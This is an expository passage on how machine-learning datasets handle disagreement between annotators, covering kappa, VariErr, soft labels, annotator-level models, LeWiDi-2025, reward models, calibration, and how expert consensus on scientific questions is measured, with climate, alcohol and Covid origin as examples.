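For contested questions, the bigger problem is that kappa doesn't distinguish slips from controversy. The two annotators above, who each slip on 10% of items, have a kappa of 0.64 when the labels are balanced. Two annotators who never slip would have the same kappa, again with balanced labels, if they came from a population that is unanimous about 64% of the comments and evenly divided about the other 36%, because they would agree on 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 82% of them. More careful annotators would improve the first dataset but not the second, because 36% of the second dataset's comments have no single right label.

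### From noise to information

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) argues that disagreement between annotators can be informative. Aroyo and Welty asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. The workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but disagreed about one that said that when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. This disagreement is a useful sign that the second sentence doesn't clearly state a relation between antibiotics and typhus.

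Aroyo and Welty claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which their experiments don't support. The workers disagreed about what a sentence expressed, but their votes don't affect whether antibiotics cure typhus. Aroyo and Welty also needed a notion of bad work, since they labelled workers as low quality for consistently disagreeing with the crowd and rarely agreeing with anyone else.

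*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested whether disagreement was noise. The task was natural language inference, in which annotators read one statement and judge whether a second is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). About 50 people rated each pair of statements on a sliding scale. If disagreement were just noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value, but if people read the pair in two ways, the ratings should form two clusters that reappear in ratings held back from the analysis.

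After filtering, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. About 20% had a substantial second cluster of ratings. In one case, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Most pairs had only one cluster, so a single label was a fair summary.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 judgements per item for ChaosNLI, the dataset described in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They included only items from two existing datasets where three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label. Small panels are least reliable on such items. Disagreement persisted on most of them, so more votes don't always produce a consensus. But the result provides little evidence of how common such items are, since the researchers chose them for their disagreement.

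The survey *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) calls the assumption of one true label "an idealization at best". It also reports that much disagreement has causes other than ambiguity. In Phrase Detectives, a game in which players decide what pronouns and other phrases refer to, 64.3% of items had some disagreement, but ambiguity caused only 12.6% of it. In another collection of the same kind, ambiguity caused 31% of the disagreement.

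Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, and argued that these differences matter for collecting data, training models and evaluating them. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, use the broader term "label variation" for all observed differences, which may include both human label variation and error.

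### Five causes of disagreement

Carelessness is the simplest cause of disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 of their 509 workers because their ratings clashed with other people's, and another 37 who had given too few usable ratings. Putting them back did not change the main findings, so a few bad workers did not cause the second clusters.

Guidelines can also be unclear. Aroyo and Welty found that workers couldn't tell "cause" from "side effect", because the definitions drew a distinction that ordinary sentences rarely express. The usual response is to write more rules, but this can raise agreement without improving the labels. One set of guidelines required annotators to treat locations as permanent, so they had to record Monica Lewinsky as being in Washington based on a sentence about her getting away from it. More rules don't always produce agreement, either. Uma and colleagues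 describe a study in which annotators disagreed about whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective, and increasingly detailed guidelines didn't settle such cases.

Some items are ambiguous no matter how good the guidelines are. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reprints an item in which someone says "yeah i can believe that". Two of four annotators thought this meant the speaker agreed, and the other two thought it might not.

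Annotators can disagree more when they have more context. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had people compare words, sentences or paragraphs, the variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the increase, but fatigue should scatter ratings rather than cluster them, and separate clusters were also more pronounced for sentences and paragraphs than for words. A paragraph gives readers more to interpret, unlike an asker's reply to a clarifying question, which can rule out a reading.

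Annotators also disagree because their backgrounds differ. In Aroyo and Welty's study, medical experts knew that haemophilia causes a joint disease, so they marked a sentence as stating this even though it mentioned only a "relationship". Non-experts read the sentence more literally, as the task required.

To study demographic differences, Pei and Jurgens (2023) built POPQUORN from 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people, chosen to match the US population in sex, age and race. They found that annotators' backgrounds, including education, affected their judgements on several tasks. The politeness part has 3,700 items with an average of 6.7 annotators each (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *Distributions In, Distributions Out*). That is enough annotators to compare groups across the whole dataset, but too few to show how each group sees any one item. DICES, a 2023 dataset about chatbot safety,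 is better for studying single items because it includes 350 conversations, each rated by more than 100 people.

Finally, annotators disagree because their values differ. Sap and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked people about their beliefs and had them rate social media posts. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call posts in African American English toxic, and less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic.

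Annotators can disagree for systematic reasons and still be wrong, so finding the cause of a disagreement doesn't settle whether a label is legitimate. Gruber and colleagues point out that researchers often reason in a circle, taking disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then using its subjectivity to justify treating the disagreement as legitimate. To avoid this, researchers need some other evidence about why annotators chose their labels.

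### How VariErr separates mistakes from variation

To collect such evidence for *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 items from ChaosNLI and explain each label in one sentence. Annotators could give an item more than one label, and they wrote 1,933 explanations in all. At least a month later, each annotator read all the explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgements.

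A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it stands by their explanation. In one item, annotators read that "they" made little effort to convert local people in Asia despite the Jesuit presence there. One annotator marked this as entailing that the Jesuits helped to convert people, and explained that "the speaker does not understand". The explanation has nothing to do with the item, and all four annotators rejected it, including the one who wrote it.

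The annotators did not uphold 221 (11.4%) of their own explanations. By the definition above, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) were errors. Removing the rejected labels left an average of 1.5 valid labels per item, so a lot of disagreement remained. It also raised Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient like kappa that can handle more than two annotators, from 0.35 to 0.50. All the items came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so 14.7% is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary datasets.

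Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether programs could find the errors by ranking all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. A random ranking would put about 15 errors in the top 100. GPT-4 put 46 there, and a ranking based on how often the other three annotators had approved a label's explanations put 47 there. At least 43 of GPT-4's 54 false alarms were valid labels on items with more than one valid label. GPT-4 could identify troublesome items, but not which of their labels were mistakes. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might do better.

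### Is a label wrong because its author rejects it?

VariErr's definition assumes that annotators who reject their own label had made a mistake. Sometimes they had, as in the Jesuits example. In another item, the text gives the price of a newspaper insert as "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and annotators had to judge whether inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the price was in cents, not dollars, but later rejected that explanation, even though two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label counts as an error in VariErr, although only the annotator's opinion had changed.

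That annotator may have noticed a real mistake, since a maximum price can't be inferred from a minimum. But the annotators saw everyone's explanations before judging their own, so some may have deferred to a better-written argument. Answering "I don't know" about one's own label also counts as rejecting it.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr data and found that whether annotators rejected their own labels depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. A typical annotator rejects an estimated 7% of their own labels, while one who is a standard deviation more self-critical rejects about 21%. Across all labels, approval also depended far more on who was judging than on who had written the explanation. Some of VariErr's "errors" may therefore reflect how strict a person was in the second round rather than how careful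 they were in the first. With only four annotators, however, the estimate of how much people vary is very rough.

The odds that annotators rejected their own explanations were also about a third lower on ambiguous items. This is to be expected, because they only had to judge whether an explanation made sense, and an ambiguous item may have several that do. Asking them to label the items again would have been a harder test of consistency.

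People often fail that test. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled techniques of social influence twice, and their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement between different annotators was lower, at about 0.32. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since people can get better with practice.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that when two annotators rescored texts, they changed their scores most where they had first disagreed most. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because a large gap is more likely when at least one first score is unusually high or low. But the pattern also fits the idea that people waver most on borderline cases. Someone who wavers between two defensible labels hasn't made a mistake by choosing either.

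VariErr can also miss mistakes. An annotator who has misunderstood what "neutral" means will probably approve their own bad explanation a month later, and the label will count as legitimate variation. If a majority of the other annotators had to approve each explanation instead, the number of valid labels would fall from 749 to 642. This would catch some stubborn mistakes, but it would also bring back majority voting, which lets a majority overrule a minority with good reasons. VariErr's method works best for finding slips that annotators recognise as their own, and it doesn't establish that the remaining labels are right.

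### Disagreement about chatbot replies

The same problem affects the preference data used in RLHF. Suppose two raters compare two replies to the question of whether eating meat is wrong. One reply sets out both sides, while the other argues for a conclusion. A rater who thinks chatbots shouldn't steer people on moral questions will prefer the first, and one who dislikes evasive answers will prefer the second, even if neither has misread anything.

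In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted annotator disagreements into four broad groups: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors. They attributed most of the disagreements to causes other than error, such as different tastes in length and format.

It is hard to tell principled disagreement from carelessness using votes alone. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) selected items from several datasets, including chatbot preferences, on which at least two raters opposed the majority, reasoning that carelessness was less likely in those cases. This filter is sensible, but it still lets some careless mistakes through. If five raters each independently make mistakes on 10% of easy comparisons, at least two of them will be mistaken on about 8% of the items.

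Another approach is to show raters some items twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats inconsistent answers as a sign that the rater is not fully committed to the work. This would catch people who click at random, but it could also penalise conscientious raters who happen to get many comparisons between nearly equal options. A fairer check would repeat only comparisons with an obvious answer.

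Reward models don't usually distinguish between these causes. A standard reward model gives each reply a score and assumes that the share of people who prefer reply A to reply B is

1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is A's score minus B's. If 60% of raters prefer the even-handed reply about meat, the best-fitting d is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It is 0.41 whether the other 40% misread the replies or wanted a chatbot that takes a position. If training then simply maximises the score, every user will get the even-handed reply, including the 40% who would have preferred the other one.

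## How can a model be trained on many judgements instead of one label?

The simplest alternative to a majority vote is to keep all the votes. If six of ten annotators call a comment offensive, the hard label is "offensive", while the soft label is 60% "offensive" and 40% "not offensive". Any model that outputs probabilities can be trained on either.

### What a soft label teaches

Training on soft labels takes four steps:

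1. Divide the votes for each label by the number of annotators. This gives the shares, p.
2. Have the model read the comment and assign a probability, q, to each label.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is −Σ p ln q, summed over the labels.
4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat for the rest of the dataset.

For the 60–40 comment, the loss depends on the model's probability for "offensive" as follows:

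| Probability of "offensive" | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain, so training pushes it towards 100%. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at 60%. A model that assigns 95% has a much higher loss because it leaves only 5% for the answers of the other four annotators.

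This works for any split because the cross-entropy is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the votes (0.67 here), which doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the vote shares. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. When the model's probability is 95%, the divergence is 1.23 − 0.67 = 0.56.

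When annotators split 60/30/10 over three labels, the best prediction under the KL divergence is 60/30/10, even if p and q swap places. Singh and colleagues wrongly say that the swap would make the best prediction 100% for the first label. The swapped divergence is 0.51 for that prediction and zero for 60/30/10. The order does matter when a model can't match the shares exactly, because the usual order penalises it more for ignoring a label that some annotators chose.

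### Do soft labels beat hard labels?

In a paper revised in July 2026, Singh and colleagues compared the two on ChaosNLI, the politeness part of POPQUORN, and 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H. For CIFAR-10H, about 50 people sorted each picture into one of ten categories, such as cat or dog. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of a fixed pretrained model. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label.

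| Dataset | Accuracy, hard → soft | KL divergence, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the models closer to the annotators' judgements without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The paper gives the average reduction in KL divergence as 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. The three reductions are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

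The models' uncertainty also matched human disagreement more closely after training. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) adjusted a whole language model instead of a small classifier and raised the same correlation from 0.49 to 0.64.

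Kohli also tested whether developers need the votes at all. Label smoothing, which doesn't use votes, makes a model less confident by mixing the hard label with an even spread over all the labels. With three labels and a 30% mix, the target becomes 80/10/10 for every item, so the targets don't indicate which items are more doubtful. Smoothing recovered about half of the improvement in KL divergence, but it didn't raise the correlation above 0.49 at any strength.

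Hard labels did slightly better than soft labels in one experiment by Inoshita and Ueno (2026), *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*. They used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments, each sorted into 28 emotion categories by three to five annotators. For their three baseline methods, training on hard labels matched the shares of annotators' votes slightly more closely than training on soft labels (a divergence of 0.516–0.524, against 0.528–0.538). So few votes per comment, spread over 28 categories, may be too sparse to learn from.

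*Embracing Diversity* (Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to contested questions, though it is also among the smallest. The researchers trained models to judge whether an article supports or opposes a claim on a controversial topic. With soft labels, the better model's accuracy rose from 56% to 60%, or six more articles out of 139, and its average confidence fell from 57% to 49%. The researchers had removed the articles on which all three annotators disagreed, where soft labels should matter most.

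### The votes can arrive one at a time

A model can also learn the shares from hard labels. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) randomly drew one annotator's vote for each example on every pass through the data and used it as the label. For the 60–40 comment, the label is "offensive" on about 60% of passes and "not offensive" on the rest, so the expected loss equals the soft-label loss. They also tried cycling through the recorded votes in a fixed order.

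On CIFAR-10H, with all the votes available, random draws and soft labels had almost the same loss on new images (0.505 and 0.510), while the majority vote had a higher loss of 0.728. With only five votes per image, random draws (0.560) and cycling (0.565) did a little better than soft labels (0.586), though each figure is based on only five training runs.

Votes have to be redrawn during training. When a vote was drawn once and kept for 50 passes, the loss rose to 0.669, most likely because the model began to memorise individual votes. A developer can therefore use ordinary hard-label software without getting worse results, provided that minority votes continue to be drawn.

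Reward models can also learn from a spread of ratings. Suppose every rater gives one reply about eating meat 3 out of 5, while half of them give another reply 1 and the other half give it 5. Both replies average 3. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts the distribution of ratings. Its predictions were more likely to have multiple peaks when human raters were more divided. To train a chatbot with this model in the usual way, developers still have to turn each distribution into one number, which means deciding how much the low ratings should count.

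### Predicting each annotator

A soft label records how many people disagreed but not who they were. If 60% of annotators call each of two comments offensive, the comments get the same soft label whether the same people objected to both or largely different people objected to each.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposes predicting each annotator's labels separately. One shared network processes the text, and each annotator has a small output layer trained only on the items that person labelled. The predictions can then be combined into a majority vote or into the share of annotators expected to choose each label. On seven subjective tasks, this method did as well as or better than the baseline models, and the spread of its predictions tracked real disagreement better than the usual measures of uncertainty.

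Giving each person a separate output layer becomes impractical when thousands of annotators each label a few items. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in their survey *Beyond Consensus*, describe models that instead represent each annotator as a list of numbers and combine it with a similar list for the text. "Jury learning" builds on this by letting a developer choose the make-up of an imaginary jury, then predicting how its members would vote. Grouping annotators who tend to agree takes fewer resources. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), modelling such groups worked better than using majority labels or a separate model for each person.

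People are hard to predict partly because they are inconsistent. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four tasks. They also report that demographic attributes don't reliably explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, so knowing someone's age and sex may not help much in predicting how they will label a sentence.

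### LeWiDi-2025

The LeWiDi-2025 competition tested both approaches on the same data. In Task A, teams predicted the soft label for each item, and in Task B they predicted each annotator's own label. Leonardelli and colleagues, who organised it, used four datasets:

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Annotators per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4–6 |
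| MultiPICo | Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 2–21 |
| Par | Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | 500 | 4 |

For the two datasets without a numerical scale, Task A used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of each label. If annotators split 60/40 on an item, a prediction of 75/25 scores 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. For the datasets with rating scales, Task A used Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the ratings are. If every annotator chose 2, a prediction of 3 scores 1 and a prediction of 6 scores 4. The Task B score was the share of individual labels that a system got wrong or, for rating scales, its average error as a fraction of the scale.

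Fifteen teams submitted predictions. Opt-ICL came first overall in both tasks, using a language model whose prompt included as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit. DeMeVa, which came second, also used a language model, with ten examples per annotator. The third-placed team, twinhter, trained a much smaller model on text-annotator pairs and beat both at predicting individual annotators' labels on the two small datasets.

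All three teams calculated their soft labels from predictions for individual annotators. This suggests that annotator-level models are useful even to someone who only wants the share of annotators who chose each label, although the teams also differed in other ways. For Opt-ICL, an annotator's earlier labels helped a great deal and demographics made almost no difference.

Individual judgements remained difficult to predict. On irony, Opt-ICL got 28.9% of labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team significantly beat that baseline. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether the systems can predict the judgements of new annotators.

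### Does training on verifiable answers hide disagreement?

Collecting many votes is expensive, so a developer might prefer to ask a language model to predict how people would split. Ni and colleagues tested how well this works for hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared DeepSeek's R1 models, which learned to reason either through RLVR or from the outputs of an RLVR-trained model, with RLHF models built on the same base models. They tested 60 setups, combining three kinds of reasoning, five model sizes, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of getting a probability.

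On items where the minority share was between a third and a half, the RLVR models came closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, they came closer to the split in 62% of comparisons but were better at identifying which items divide people in only 40%.

Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Asking the RLHF models to reason step by step improved their predictions on the disputed items in 70% of comparisons. Without examples in the prompt, the RLVR models did worse on average than RLHF models that reasoned, but on four of the five datasets they did better than RLHF models that answered immediately.

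None of the models did well on the disputed items. Their estimates missed the true share by 19 to 29 percentage points on average, depending on the kind of model. Always answering "50%" would have missed by at most 17 points, because Ni and colleagues had chosen items with splits between 33–67 and 50–50. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody told the models that every item was disputed. But a small model trained on thousands of human labels missed by only 9 points on disputed chatbot preferences.

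Ni and colleagues looked for the cause by reading 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 reasoned from the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model considered how people from different backgrounds might react. This is probably because RLVR rewards models for finding the one correct answer to maths and coding problems, so they learn to look for one in other tasks too, but 40 cases are too few to establish this explanation.

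A later experiment supports part of the explanation. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one 7-billion-parameter model on ChaosNLI with two rewards. One favoured putting most of the probability on the majority label, and the other favoured matching the share of annotators who chose each label. Before training, the distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares was 0.375. The first reward raised it to 0.477, and the second lowered it to 0.192. The second also made the model better at predicting the majority label (74% against 70%). So rewarding one answer can make a model reflect disagreement less accurately on the task it is trained on, though this doesn't show that rewarding maths answers does the same to judgements about hate speech.

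The distance fell to 0.181 when Wu and colleagues also multiplied the reward by how divided the annotators were, so that disputed items would count for more. By their own formulas, this should have had almost no effect, so the extra gain may be due to chance. The training method subtracts the average reward for a question from each reward, then divides by the spread of rewards for that question, which cancels the multiplier.

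### What newer models do

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, before and after they reasoned about an item. In 19 of 21 comparisons, reasoning brought the models' probabilities slightly closer to the shares of people who chose each label. This fits the finding that reasoning alone isn't the problem. However, a model trained to reason may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once, which could make the improvement look larger.

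They then gave each model reasoning that another model had written. On one dataset, the choice of reasoning explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in how closely the models' probabilities matched the human shares. Most of the variation in closeness depended on which model was answering. The reasoning determined which answer the model ranked first but had little influence on how much probability it gave the others.

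Commercial models' answers also vary less than people's. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked 25 to 30 people, and eight models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how likely one event was given another. For example, if there was an accident on the highway, how likely is it that traffic was worse than usual? They asked each model every question 30 times. The models' answers almost never varied as much as people's, and matched people's least well when people were unsure.

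However, repeatedly sampling a model's answers tests whether they vary as a crowd's do, not whether the model can predict the crowd's answers. A person who gives the same answer 30 times may know that others would disagree. Ni and colleagues found that in over 90% of comparisons, asking a model to state how people's answers would split was more accurate than sampling its own answers.

In *Beyond Hard Labels* (November 2026), Wang and Li asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each label. In all six comparisons, these probabilities were closer to the share of people who chose each label than the models' single most likely label was. This is a weak test, because a single label can't express any disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagree with one another mostly about the texts that people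 also disagree about.

Newer models therefore capture disagreement. But Wang and Li turned reasoning off, and none of these studies compares matched RLVR and RLHF models as Ni and colleagues did. It is therefore unclear whether the RLVR effect persists in current systems.

### How many annotators, and which ones?

Most datasets have only a few votes per item, which give a poor estimate of the share of people who would choose a given label. The standard error of a share p estimated from n annotators is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true share of 60%, that is 22 percentage points with five annotators, 11 with twenty and 5 with a hundred. With five annotators, the estimate will be 40% or 80% about half the time.

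This does less harm in training than it seems to, because the errors go in both directions and a model learns from thousands of items. Singh and colleagues got a clear improvement on POPQUORN with fewer than seven annotators per item. Kohli trained models on random subsets of the ChaosNLI votes and found that ten annotators gave about 90% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but that recognising which items were disputed took 20 to 50 annotators. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) similarly found little benefit beyond 20 annotators when measuring how polarised people are.

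Testing requires more votes per item than training does. If the true share is 60% and a model predicts exactly 60%, the model will still appear to be off by an average of 17 percentage points when its prediction is compared with the votes of a five-person panel. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably collect a few votes per item for training and many more for a small test set.

Adding annotators doesn't correct an unrepresentative panel. Suppose 30% of younger people and 70% of older people would call a comment offensive, and 80% of the annotators are young. With many annotators, the soft label will be close to 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. If the two groups are equally large in the population, the population's figure is 50%. Annotator-level models can correct for this by predicting each group separately and reweighting, as jury learning does. But someone still has to decide whose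 judgement should count, and no formula can settle that. A website's users, a country's adults and the people a comment insults may all give different shares.

Soft labels also preserve mistakes. If everyone agrees about an item but each annotator misclicks 10% of the time, the soft label will be about 90/10, and the model will learn to predict disagreement that doesn't exist. Checks like the second round of VariErr could remove some of these mistakes before anyone calculates the soft labels.

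### Calibration when people disagree

Developers usually measure calibration by grouping a model's answers by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The average gap across groups is the expected calibration error. Baan, Aziz and colleagues showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) that this measure fails when "correct" means "matches the majority".

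Suppose annotators split 60–40 on each of 100 comments, and a model gives the majority label a probability of 60% each time. Its probabilities match the annotators' split exactly. But its top answer is the majority label every time, so by this measure it is underconfident by 40 points. A model that gave the majority label 100% every time would get a perfect score.

This happens with real data too. Baan and colleagues used part of ChaosNLI to test a hypothetical model that reproduced the human shares exactly. Its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. Kohli's soft-label model was closer to the annotators' shares than the hard-label model on every measure, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.098 against 0.036. A developer who chose between Kohli's models by calibration error would pick the hard-label model, which shows less of the annotators' disagreement.

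Baan and colleagues suggest comparing the model's probabilities with the share of people who chose each answer, item by item. They add up the absolute differences and halve the total, so a model's 95/5 split against a human 60/40 split gives 0.35. This is the better measure if the goal is to predict people's judgements, though it needs many votes per item. It doesn't replace ordinary calibration on questions of fact.

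### A share of opinion is not a probability of truth

Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target for training. They are right if the question is about how people would read or react to something. For example, the correct answer to "Would people find this comment offensive?" can be "about 60% would".

Soft labels are wrong for many other questions. If 60% of annotators believe that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, a soft label would train the model to give this myth a probability of 60%. A hard label would be worse because it would push the model towards certainty, but neither label would teach the model that the claim is false.

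Even when annotators are better than chance, the share who choose an answer can be very different from the probability that it is correct. If 100 annotators each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes/no question and make their mistakes independently, a 60–40 split puts the odds in favour of the majority at 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to 1 (assuming both answers were equally likely to begin with). That is a probability of over 99.9%. With five such annotators and a 3–2 split, the probability is 60%, the same as the share. But if the annotators all picked up the same myth from the same source, their mistakes aren't independent and the majority may well be wrong.

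Developers need to decide what annotators' votes are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators' judgements: extension, evidence and authority. If annotators extend the developer's own judgement, a vote that departs from the developer's rules is a mistake. If their votes are evidence about a fact, the developer should weigh them by reliability, as Dawid and Skene did, and a better source can overrule them all. If annotators have authority, as they might when deciding what counts as rude in their own community, the model should perhaps learn the share of votes each answer received.

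If 60% of annotators answer yes to "Is eating meat wrong?" and 40% answer no, the split describes the annotators, not the probability that eating meat is wrong. A model can report the split accurately without treating it as a degree of confidence.

For "Does moderate drinking harm health?", the share of annotators choosing each answer would depend on whether they were members of the public, family doctors or epidemiologists. Xu and Jurgens warn that true experts may be outnumbered on complex tasks. A soft label drawn from all three groups would mostly reflect the group that was cheapest to hire.

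## How can disputed science be told apart from settled science?

A grader who wants to penalise a one-sided answer about moderate drinking, but not a one-sided answer about whether humans are warming the climate, has to know which of the two questions is open. There are two ways to get this wrong. False balance presents a settled matter as open, and false consensus presents an open matter as settled. (Psychologists also use "false consensus" for people's tendency to overestimate how many others agree with them, which is a different thing.)

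In the classic study of false balance, *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains all of it, although climate scientists were nowhere near evenly divided. The reporters were following a professional norm of quoting both sides, which works well for a tax bill but badly for a question that scientists have largely answered.

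Every sentence in such an article can be true, so a grader who checks claims one at a time will find no mistake. The grader can miss false consensus in the same way. "Studies show that moderate drinkers live longer" is accurate about many studies, but it misleads readers if the answer leaves out why other researchers distrust those studies.

### Measuring agreement

The most direct way to find out whether experts agree is to ask them. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman did this in 2009 with a short survey of Earth scientists. Of the 77 climate specialists actively publishing on the subject, 75 (97%) said that human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among all 3,146 respondents the figure was 82%, and among economic geologists it was 47%. The result depends heavily on who counts as an expert. It also depends on the wording, since someone who thinks humans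 cause a third of the warming could call that "significant". Only about 31% of the scientists invited took part.

Counting papers, unlike surveying scientists, doesn't depend on who replies. John Cook and colleagues (2013) rated the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers and found that 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position. Of the abstracts that took a position, 97% endorsed it. Researchers rarely restate what their readers already accept, so the 32.6% doesn't mean that everyone else disagreed, as critics sometimes suggest. A bigger weakness of these counts is that they treat papers as independent evidence, even though the fiftieth study of alcohol adds very little if all fifty share the same flaw.

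In an assessment report, a panel tries to fix this by weighing the evidence instead of counting it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called human influence on warming "unequivocal" in 2021. But reports are slow, a single agreed text can hide dissent, and the conclusion depends on what the panel was asked. For example, two reviews for the US government reached very different conclusions about alcohol. In December 2024, the National Academies concluded with moderate certainty that moderate drinkers have a lower risk of death from any cause than people who never drink. In January 2025, a draft report for a federal committee estimated that people who have more than seven drinks a week face a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying from alcohol. The National Academies compared groups of people, while the draft modelled deaths that alcohol causes. A model that cited only one of these reports could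 make the matter look settled.

These measures have different weaknesses, so they are most convincing when they agree, as they do about the cause of recent warming. But they measure opinion, which can be wrong even when it is widely shared. A survey of doctors in 1980 would have found wide agreement that stress and excess acid cause stomach ulcers, but most ulcers turned out to involve a bacterium. It therefore also helps to check whether separate kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and whether the majority has an answer to the dissenters' best argument.

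Narrowing the claim before measuring agreement helps, because a field such as climate science contains both settled and unsettled questions. Scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but they are much less sure how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

### The origin of Covid-19

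Labels on a scientific claim can change quickly, as they did for claims about the origin of Covid-19. Facebook announced its decisions on these claims in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a post it later updated with new announcements.

- February 8, 2021: After consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, Facebook began removing the claim that Covid-19 "is man-made or manufactured". The same announcement listed the claim that vaccines cause autism.
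- May 26, 2021: Facebook stopped removing the claim about the virus, citing "ongoing investigations" into its origin. President Biden ordered a 90-day intelligence review the same day.
- August 2021: The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released a summary of that review. Most agencies leaned towards a natural origin with low confidence, and one favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Energy Department's lab-leak pivot likely not driven by new intelligence, records suggest*.
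- June 2023: The National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, the FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory incident, and the CIA was undecided, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.
- January 2025: The CIA came down on the side of a laboratory origin, with "low confidence" and no new intelligence, according to AllSides' *New CIA assessment claims COVID-19 virus 'probably' came from Chinese laboratory* (2025).
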